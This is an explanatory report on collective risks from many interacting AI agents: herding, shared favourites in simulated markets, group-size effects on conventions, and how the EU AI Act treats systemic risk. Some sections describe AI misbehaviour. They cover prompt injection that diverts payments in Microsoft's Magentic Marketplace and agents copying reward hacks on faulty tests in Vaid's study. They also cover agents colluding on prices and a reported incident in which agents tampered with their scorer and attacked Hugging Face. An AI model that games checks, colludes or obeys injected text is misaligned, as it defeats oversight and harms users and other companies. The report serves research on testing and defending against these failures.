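In what economists call an information cascade, people's actions no longer reveal what they privately know. Agreement alone does not prove that a cascade has formed. *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010) points out that observers can still learn something from people's actions even when everyone takes the same one.

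If the label is less accurate than people, so that k is below 1, the first person follows her own impression. If she disagrees with the label, the next person's impression counts too, and the crowd can correct the label's mistake. If people's impressions are right 70% of the time and the label is right 65% of the time, the crowd in this model ends up right 79% of the time. If the label's accuracy rises to 75%, everyone follows it, and the crowd's accuracy falls to 75%. The more accurate label would score higher on a benchmark even though it makes the crowd less accurate.

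Real people are less extreme. When Lu and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier experiment, the average person gave the label less weight than their own impression but as much as the judgments of three to six other people. A minority relied on the label heavily enough to start a cascade at once. In simulations, the crowd retained more independent information when different people got labels from different AI systems.

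### A freight market in which agents share a favourite

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) examine what happens when buyers share a preference and sellers have limited capacity. Fifty agents act for companies with goods to send. Every day for 30 days, each agent picks three of 20 carriers and ranks them by price, customer rating, size and specialty. The load goes to the highest-ranked carrier with room, and if all three are full, nobody carries it. Carriers raise their prices when demand exceeds their capacity and lower them when they have room to spare. Each delivery adds a review to the carrier's rating.

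In the standard version, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents put the same carrier first on day one, depending on the market. Even the largest carrier could take only about four average loads a day. No agent had seen another's choice, and Ezaki and colleagues write that the agents "share a prior rather than observe one another". Models from Anthropic and Google had the same favourite when they faced the same carriers. In one market, that favourite was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability, so choosing it was sensible for each agent.

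The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on day one. Over the month, their share fell by almost half, because full carriers turned loads away and the favourites became more expensive. In one run, the original favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12%. When the researchers made prices adjust more slowly, the decline took longer but ended at about the same level, so the limits on capacity caused most of the decline.

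Ratings did not keep the early winners ahead either. Carriers with few or no reviews picked up the displaced loads and earned better ratings. One excellent carrier began with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews, served 81 loads and finished at 0.84. But as the market adjusted, the average price customers paid rose by about 80% over the month, and the average gain from a shipment halved. A test that stopped after one day would overstate the lasting concentration, and one that measured only the final day would miss these changes along the way.

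| Version of the market | First choices going to the top three carriers at the end of the month |
|---|---|
| Carriers chosen at random | 18% |
| Agents see each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% |
| Agents use models from three companies | 41% |
| Standard version | 46% |

Showing the remaining capacity also more than doubled the customers' average gain. Mixing models from three companies made no clear difference, although pairing different models greatly reduced agreement in the naming experiment. A likely reason is that the choice of a city or a letter is arbitrary, so it depends on each model's own tendencies, while in the freight market some carriers are better on the listed criteria. Using models from different suppliers can offset these tendencies, but it does not prevent crowding when every competent adviser would recommend the same option.

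The choice of model still affected the long-run result. When agents could see all 20 carriers, the top three ended with a 51% share with Google's model. With Anthropic's, their final share stayed between 25% and 31% however many carriers the agents saw. A developer could discover such a difference before release, but would need to simulate many markets, because the final share in the standard version ranged from about a third to two thirds, depending largely on which carriers and loads a market contained.

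Ezaki's team used one wording of the instructions for all companies, changing only each company's stated priority. The team regards the crowding on day one as an upper limit. Real companies would write different instructions and have different contracts. The study also includes no comparison with human freight buyers.

### A marketplace that rewards speed

In the freight market, simple formulas set the carriers' prices. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation from Microsoft, AI agents represent the sellers as well as the buyers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one.

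A purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement. The researchers value a successful order at twice its average price and a failed one at zero, and the customer's gain is that value minus the price paid. If an order costs $10 on average, the right meal at $9 brings a gain of $11, and the wrong meal at $9 brings a loss of $9. The sum of these gains and losses is the score for the whole market.

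When the search returned only the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible score. With an ordinary search, the leading commercial models did worse but still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 cut the score by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

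The agents also strongly favoured whichever business replied first. They accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and usually ignored the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times (60% against 13%) in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 hired contractors.

If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first. But when this habit is common across a market, a business can gain more from replying faster than from improving its service or cutting its price. This is a prediction, not a result of the simulation, because the businesses could not learn from earlier sales. Running more rounds with sellers that can adapt would show whether they start to compete on speed.

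Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the customers' agents. They invented awards and reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or used prompt injection (inserting text that looks like instructions to the agent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Prompt injection often made agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models send all payments to the dishonest business. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, so a dishonest business can use it on every customer whose agent runs on that model.

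Most of these models are now outdated, so the rankings matter less than the method. Microsoft published the software, which lets a developer run the same tests on an unreleased model.

### Whether artificial people behave like real ones

Comparisons with human data come mostly from laboratory experiments. Hansen and Lee, who ran their own, summarise three others from 2025. Henning and colleagues found that AI traders priced assets close to their true value. Muntoni found that AI traders produced steadier prices than people did, but that this depended on the temperature setting and the instructions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that AI traders' price expectations varied less than people's. These results suggest that artificial traders are calmer and more uniform than human ones, so a simulated market may look stable because its traders lack the human tendency to panic.

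Lack of variety is a particular problem when one model plays everybody. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, 50 people free to give any answer gave about 19 different answers per question, on average. Fifty runs of a single model gave between 1.4 and 12.4, depending on the model. Simulating a million people with the same model would add very little variety.

This can bias a result in either direction. In the freight market, similar agents caused more crowding. But suppose 100 savers each withdraw their money once a certain number of others have done so. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, each withdrawal triggers the next until everybody has withdrawn. If 100 copies of a model all have the average threshold of about 50, nobody withdraws, so the simulation misses the bank run even though its average threshold is right.

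Researchers often try to add variety with personas, which are instructions to act as a person with a certain age, occupation or other traits. Ballestero's team gave the models the profiles of 50 real participants. The models then behaved somewhat more like people, but they still agreed with each other more often than people did when they should have differed. Hansen and Lee found that personas made little difference to trading, and that the models didn't refer to their personas when giving their reasons.

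Agents that represent copies of one product, such as a shopping assistant used by thousands of customers, can realistically be identical except for their instructions. Agents that represent customers should vary as much as real people do. A simulation that uses one model for both cannot show how much of the crowding comes from the product and how much from the artificial customers.

Results can also change with the model or the wording. Hansen and Lee replaced the white and blue signals with green for good news and red for bad, and the models followed their signals in 99% of decisions. When they reversed the colours, the figure fell to 51%, although the instructions explained what each colour meant. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 did about as well as before. A finding from one model and one wording may therefore not hold for the next version.

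A developer could reduce these problems by using several models and wordings, and by taking human decisions from real data where they exist. Hansen and Lee used real decisions in a simulated market where half the traders behaved like their AI agents and half like the London professionals. In the version where herding is never profitable, the price still approached its true value quickly. But the method assumes that professionals would trade alongside AI the same way they traded in 2009, so it can't show the changes in people's behaviour that Leibo wants a simulation to reveal.

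The best check would be to simulate an earlier release and compare the predicted effects with what happened. OpenAI did this for replayed conversations. Neither the freight study nor Magentic Marketplace included a similar check. For now, market simulations are more useful for finding ways a market might fail, and for comparing models and market rules, than for predicting the size of an effect.

### What financial authorities simulate

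The Bank of England already uses simulations to study AI. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden wrote in a letter that the Bank was analysing how AI's development and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that the Bank was also working with authorities abroad on ways to simulate AI trading agents. Insurance Journal (2026) adds that testing would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off.

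In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England says it expects the risks to grow, possibly fast, as firms adopt more advanced AI. Its Financial Policy Committee therefore asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank was also setting up a permanent team of about six to ten people to build agent-based models of stress across whole markets, according to Risk.net's *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses*.

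The Bank of England is concerned both about trading agents copying each other and about agents relying on the same sources. In June, Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be needed (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, the committee considered agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a committee member, added that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

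A formal stress test of herding is less advanced. In October the Bank was still considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will include advanced AI, but it concerns cyber incidents and the disruption they cause (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026).

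A useful test of trading agents would give many of them the same news, let their trades move prices and run for many rounds. It would also need the versions that banks use. A developer can test its general-purpose model before release, but a bank may later tune that model for profit, which could make the agents more likely to herd. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, instructions about profitable trades raised herding from zero to almost half of all decisions. The tuned agents would therefore have to be tested after the developer releases the model and before the bank lets them trade.

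## Groups of interacting agents and the effect of their number

A simulated market with 50 agents does not show whether 500 would behave the same way. Most studies of interacting agents compare a single agent with a group of one fixed size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the group size and found that it can change what a group decides.

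### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how conventions arise, such as a common greeting or a shared word for something. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each then learns what its partner chose and remembers its last five encounters. The instructions do not mention a wider group, and agents gain points only by matching their current partner, yet the whole population usually ends up using the same word.

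Flint and colleagues used 11 pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". They tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B. All the agents in a group were copies of the same model.

Calling a model for every encounter would be too expensive in a large group. But an agent remembers at most five encounters, each with four possible results (two words for the agent, two for its partner), so there are only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. The researchers showed the model each of these and recorded in a table how likely it was to choose each word next. In the simulation, an agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with the recorded probability. This allowed groups of up to a million agents, according to Quadir's statement on the study for City St George's, University of London.

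In the study's preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) describe two checks of this shortcut. They had Phi-4 answer 1,000 times for each of the 64 possible memories of three encounters. In four cases the answers differed significantly from the table, about as many as chance would produce. They also ran groups of live models for three combinations of model and word pair, and got results close to the simulated ones. The second check is weaker because, with only 20 to 50 live runs per group size, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The prompt made the models answer before giving reasons, so a model that reasons first might choose differently.

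### How a group departs from its members

An agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, shows its individual leaning. The researchers compared this leaning with the results of 1,000 simulated groups of 24 agents and found three kinds of difference.

A group can amplify, create or reverse a leaning among its agents. GPT-4o and Llama agents preferred "Mexican" to "American" at the start, and their groups settled on "Mexican" even more often. Agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". Individual agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but the groups more often settled on "gay".

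Different models can also lead to opposite results. Individual agents leaned nearly the same way between "her" and "his" in all four models, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". A test of individual agents' first choices would have shown almost no difference between these models.

In the traditional mathematical version of the game, agents have fixed leanings, and groups can only amplify them. Groups of language models can also develop new ones, because the models react to what they remember. In an earlier experiment, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery (who now publishes as Flint), Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had Llama 3.1 agents choose between the letters Q and M. On their first turn, the agents chose each letter about half the time. When an agent had played M against Q and then Q against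 M, failing both times, it chose M next in 85% of cases. With every Q and M swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. By the third encounter, agents chose M about 56% of the time overall. An agent that had just matched its partner nearly always repeated its letter, so M's advantage grew with every success.

### Why larger groups become predictable

The table shows how often groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" instead of "White".

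| Number of agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

In a group of three agents, a few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome. In a large group, luck tends to even out, so a small tendency that the agents share has more influence on the outcome. Similarly, a slight bias in voting advice matters more when more voters receive it. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also finds that random drift matters less in larger populations.

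The group size at which the outcome becomes certain is 2 for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White". Size can also change the direction of the result, since Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more.

Flint and colleagues explain the certainty with a mean-field model, which replaces chance encounters with their average effect. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is k. Then

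dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The term −xₖ represents agents that lose memory k because of a new encounter. In the sum, xᵢxⱼ is the chance that an agent with memory i meets one with memory j, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has memory k. The sum therefore represents the agents that acquire memory k. Each of the 1,365 memories has its own equation of this form.

The equations contain no element of chance and every agent starts with an empty memory, so the model's table of choices fixes the result in advance. For most combinations of model and word pair, a group that fully agrees on the favoured word returns to it after a small disturbance. Agreement on the other word can also be stable, but a large group that starts with empty memories does not reach it. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", neither kind of agreement is stable, and large groups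 never settle.

A test with one group size can therefore mislead. Someone who repeatedly tests groups of ten GPT-4o agents will see different results and may conclude that the outcome is unpredictable. Two such groups agree only about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²), but two groups of 1,000 almost always agree. If many companies each ran 1,000 agents, they could all end up with the same convention without any contact. A test with two Llama agents would miss the reversal, and a test with 1,000 agents would overstate how uniform the results would be in a product that uses teams of ten. Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, says in Quadir's statement that "you have to sweep the range" of group sizes.

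*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects to calling these results norms, because a real convention could have turned out differently. Above the threshold, the setup of the game and the choice of model decide the outcome. The objection to the word "norm" is fair, and it also means that testers can predict such an outcome before release.

### How a few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds on to a convention. With live models and ten letters to choose from, groups of 24 agents agreed on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds (a round has as many encounters as there are agents). In the next experiment, they took groups that already agreed on one of two letters and added a committed minority of agents that always used the other.

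The minority of committed agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. In a similar experiment with people, the figure was about 25%. The favoured letter was harder to replace than the less favoured one, which some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned even without committed agents. These groups were small, but the range is so wide that a developer could not safely estimate one model's figure from the human figure or another model's.

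The position of the committed agents also matters. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the simulated agents from the 2026 study in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had many contacts and most had few, the median committed minority needed was 3% if its members were the best-connected agents, 16% if they were spread at random and 35% if they were the least connected.

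The network seldom changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs regardless of the network or the number of agents. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he", where adding agents made "she" more likely to win in one network and "he" in another. When any agent could meet any other, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with more. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

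Words in a game have no consequences, but similar effects appear with real opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, mostly political. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' positions and stated its own. If m is the share of agents that support position A minus the share that support B, the probability that an agent chooses A is close to

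½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority and h how far it leans towards A. (The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.)

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards A. But if 95% of the group already supports B, an agent chooses A only about 4% of the time, so the group stays with B even though every member leans towards A. With β = 2, a group can get stuck in this way if its members lean towards A but would choose it less than about 74% of the time in an evenly divided group.

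By this measure, groups using a Gemini 2.5 model could get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs, and groups using GPT-5 mini on about 30%. In one case, 35 agents with a fixed opinion were added to a group of 50, and the group kept that opinion after the researchers removed these agents. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The agents saw only a list of positions, without arguments or evidence, which probably made them more likely to follow the majority than they would be in a real discussion.

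### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy one another's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty automatic test. The agent could pass only by breaking an explicit rule, so an honest agent would fail or report the fault.

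Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, cheating was less common, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of those cheats still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, a relative increase of about 40% a round.

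Copying was not the only cause. About 21 of a network's 191 unplanted agents (11%) cheated, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail without cheating. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the gap between 44% and 2% may partly reflect differences between the problems. Vaid's experiments that changed only what an agent could see are better evidence that agents copy cheating.

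The number of agents had little effect by itself. When agents had no earlier work to look at, none of the 155 in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did. A larger team is riskier because one agent's cheating can reach more agents, particularly if they all read the same record.

Warnings worked well if they came before the system accepted a cheat. When agents could see one unmarked cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. With one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, only 2 did. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests.

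The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result for one model and task is weak evidence about others. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself.

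Passaro and colleagues cite a similar incident outside such experiments, in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised joint projects to tamper with the program that scored their work, which led to a successful cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face.

### What carries over to real products

Flint and colleagues limit the scope of their result. They measured a gap between what agents prefer alone and what they choose together, and do not claim that either choice conflicts with human values. The words had no context, all the agents were copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. The four models are also now old. In a variant of the game where agents gave short reasons for their choices, leanings still appeared and grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet tested whether reversals also occur.

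Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a different objection to the experiment by Ashery and colleagues. The naming game is well known, so the models may have read about it in training and reproduced the expected agreement. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that memory of the published game would not explain why the leanings differ between models. The reply is convincing about which word wins, but less convincing about why the groups agree at all. A developer should therefore also use test tasks that the model cannot have read about.

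Real systems often mix models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 24 agents from one model family, with eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model. Each model started with its own meaningless label. In all seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the group most often adopted the label that the strongest model had started with. When a group combined three models of similar size from different families, none had a clear advantage. Adding a few copies of a powerful new model to an existing system could therefore change what the whole system does, and a test of the new model alone would not reveal this.

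A tester cannot predict how a group of different models will behave by averaging the results for each model alone in a group. *More than Independent* (2026) measured how often copies of models colluded by settling on matching titles. All 28 mixed groups of 16 copies colluded less often than the average of the unmixed groups, weighted by each model's share of the mixture, because copies matched most easily with other copies of the same model.

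More realistic tasks also show effects of group size. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of 10 to 80 Claude agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. With two older models, the share of changes that made it into the shared program fell steeply as the teams grew. Newer models avoided most of this loss, though two of them did so mainly because their agents rarely worked on the same files. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In a pricing game, groups of three to eight agents colluded to keep prices up, even without a private channel for messages.

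For a real product, the relevant number is the number of agents that affect one another, which can be far smaller than the number of users. If a million people each use a separate assistant and the assistants don't interact, each assistant is a group of one. The groups are much larger if the assistants negotiate with one another, post on the same forum or edit the same documents.

### A test that varies the group

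To test for these effects, a developer could first build tables of the model's choices on many simple questions and use them to simulate groups of 2 to 100,000 agents. It would then run small groups with the live model to check the simulations. Finally, it would give teams of agents realistic work, including in each team a few planted agents that break a rule or insist on a bad convention.

The table below gives a rough cost, assuming a price of $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) and 1,000 tokens per answer in the first two stages.

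| Stage | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of choices | 50 questions, 85 possible memories of up to three encounters, 100 answers each | $4,250 |
| Live groups | 5 questions, groups of 3, 10, 30 and 100, 50 runs of 15 rounds each | $10,700 |
| Realistic work | Teams of 5, 20 and 80, two mixes of models, two networks, 20 runs each | $50,400 |

The last figure assumes 600,000 tokens per agent, because a team of 45 agents in one of Anthropic's experiments wrote 27 million tokens while searching for software flaws. It excludes the tokens agents would use to read one another's messages. The two mixes could be a team of only the new model and a team in which half the agents use its predecessor. In one network, every agent would read a shared record, and in the other, each would see the work of only six others. The planted agents should sometimes occupy the best-connected positions,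 where they can do the most damage.

The test costs about $65,000, which is cheap for a company that trains leading models. For each group size, the developer should report how often groups reach each outcome, how many planted agents are needed to change that outcome, and how many other agents copy a planted violation. Twenty runs have an 88% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in one group in ten, but only an 18% chance of revealing one that occurs in one group in a hundred.

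The simulations cover very large groups but only simple choices, while the realistic tasks have used at most 80 agents. A single run of those tasks with 10,000 agents would cost about $60,000. A developer that had tested teams of up to 80 could release the model with a limit of 80 agents per shared workspace, and raise the limit as it tests larger teams.

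## What EU law requires for models with wide reach

The AI Act, a European Union (EU) law, requires companies that release the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess systemic risks. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages.

The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach, but it also requires a link to advanced capabilities. Many collective risks come from ordinary abilities, such as writing a cover letter or recommending a route, so it is unclear whether the definition covers them.

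### What makes a risk systemic

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, collect the passages of the Act that mention reach. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the research service of the European Commission (the EU's executive body). Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has three features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
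- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread widely along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use them.

Reach is one of two ways to have a significant impact on the market, but a systemic risk must also be linked to high-impact capabilities. If an older model that competitors have overtaken gives many harmful answers only because millions of people use it, those answers may not count as a systemic risk.

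Which risks count depends largely on how one reads the words "specific to". Under a narrow reading, a risk counts only if less advanced models could not cause it. Under a broad reading, it counts if the most advanced models cause it, even if others do too. The flattery in GPT-4o could qualify under the broad reading but not the narrow one, because much weaker models can also flatter people.

The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain the law but create no duties, give more weight to reach. According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Recital 111 describes a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach. The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* likewise explains that models could carry systemic risks if they are "very capable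 or widely used".

### How a model comes under the rules

A model comes under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about a month for this. The amount of computation used in training is easy to check before release, but it does not depend on how many people use the model.

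Two of the Annex XIII criteria for the Commission's own decisions concern users. The Commission must consider the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. It must also consider whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

Counting business users can miss concentrated harm. The vendor pymetrics used hiring algorithms to assess about 3.4 million applicants for only 156 employers. A language model with the same customers would fall far below the threshold of 10,000 business users, but it could reject the same people at many companies.

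The rules for classifying a model also fit poorly with the definition of systemic risk. The Commission could bring a model under the rules because of its reach, and the company would then have to assess systemic risks. But these must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so on the narrow reading the company might not have to assess the harms that made the model's reach a concern.

### What a provider does before release

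The Act leaves the details of the assessment to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to comply. Providers (the Act's term for companies that put models on the market) can also comply in other ways.

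The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with systemic risks. A provider that signs the Code begins with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include risks to democratic processes, economic security, non-discrimination and public mental health. It then analyses the characteristics and causes of each risk and keeps those it considers systemic. Whatever this analysis shows, it must also assess four risks:

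- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could help someone cause an attack or accident.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

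For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for harmful manipulation might involve a campaign that uses the model to talk with millions of voters in the week before an election.

The provider then gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as surveys, expert interviews and records of past incidents. It must also test the model. The Code allows many kinds of test besides benchmarks, including simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people perform a task. The tests can cover a model's effects as well as its capabilities. The provider uses all this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

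The Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That is long enough to simulate a market or a group of agents many times, but far too short for a trial like the French trial of job counselling. Its evaluation standards do not mention varying the number of users or agents, so a provider could meet them by testing a single copy of the model.

The provider defines risk tiers, based on what the model can do, to decide whether the risks are acceptable. It may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. For risks other than the four mandatory ones, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It could therefore use a collective criterion, such as a limit on the share of good applicants whom every employer would reject.

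The provider may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for errors in the assessment. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting access, then assess the risks again. One safeguard in the Code is to expand access gradually while monitoring how people use the model. If the stages were long enough, a provider could use them to deliberately vary the share of users who have access.

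Before release, the provider also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains how the provider expects people to use the model, why the risks are acceptable, and which foreseeable conditions would make that conclusion no longer hold. Reach could be one of these conditions. For example, a provider that had tested teams of up to 80 agents could state that its conclusion does not hold for larger teams. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

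The Code requires less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from small differences that do not materially raise risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different scenarios for harm and know of no change in behaviour that would materially increase risk. If the model meets these conditions, the provider does not need independent outside testers or a public summary. An update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 could qualify, because the main change was in behaviour that OpenAI had not measured.

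### Where collective risks appear in the Code

Appendix 1 of the Code lists characteristics that providers should consider when they decide whether a risk is systemic. These include whether the risk increases with a model's reach and whether it can cause chain reactions or set off other systemic risks. Such characteristics can strengthen the case that a risk is systemic, but a link to high-impact capabilities is essential under both the appendix and the Act.

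The same appendix lists possible causes of systemic risk. One is the number of business users and end-users, including people who use the model through other products. Others are interacting with other AI systems, "colluding" with them, and failing to coordinate with them. The list could therefore cover failures that add up across users, agents that copy one another's cheating, and the crowding in the freight market.

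The list does not include correlated errors, where models from different companies make the same mistake without interacting. Each provider assesses only its own model. The list is not exhaustive, so a provider could add this risk, but it would need answers from its competitors' models to measure it.

The table shows where three collective harms would fit.

| Harm | Closest entries in the Code | Link to high-impact capabilities |
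|---|---|---|
| People's texts and ideas become more alike | Society as a whole, freedom of expression, number of users | Weak, because small open models also repeat themselves |
| Trading agents herd and deepen a fall in prices | Economic security, failure to coordinate, chain reactions | Stronger, because firms need capable agents before they can let them trade alone |
| A public office receives more comments than its staff can read | Democratic processes, ability to work at high volume | Weak, because older models can already write a polished comment |

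The herding market fits best, but it is hard for the provider to test. The Code asks providers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build a model into. But a bank may tune the model for profit after release, and this can make the model more likely to herd.

Biased voting advice is similar to harmful manipulation, which every provider must assess. However, the Code describes that risk as "strategic distortion", and nothing suggests that the chatbots in the Dutch test favoured two parties strategically. A provider could run persuasion experiments for this part of the assessment without measuring which parties its model's ordinary advice favours.

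### How to count a model's users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, including through products other companies built on it. They exclude people who only read AI-generated articles or receive automated decisions, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. This exclusion makes reach measurable but leaves out the applicants in the hiring example, who may never use the model that rejects them.

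Their method counts everyone who sends a model more than a set number of requests within a given period, such as a month. They suggest setting the minimum above one request, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Companies would count registered users where possible and internet addresses otherwise. Each company that offers access to a model would report its figures every month, and the authority would add them up for each model.

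Suppose a developer's own chatbot has 4 million users in the EU, and the developer also sells access to a company whose study app has 2 million users. The developer sees the app's owner as a single customer, so its own figures would omit a third of the total. If the owner also reports its users, the two counts add up to 6 million. If 500,000 people use both products, the true figure is 5.5 million, so the sum is 9% too high. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have little effect. An error of this size would matter only for a model close to the threshold.

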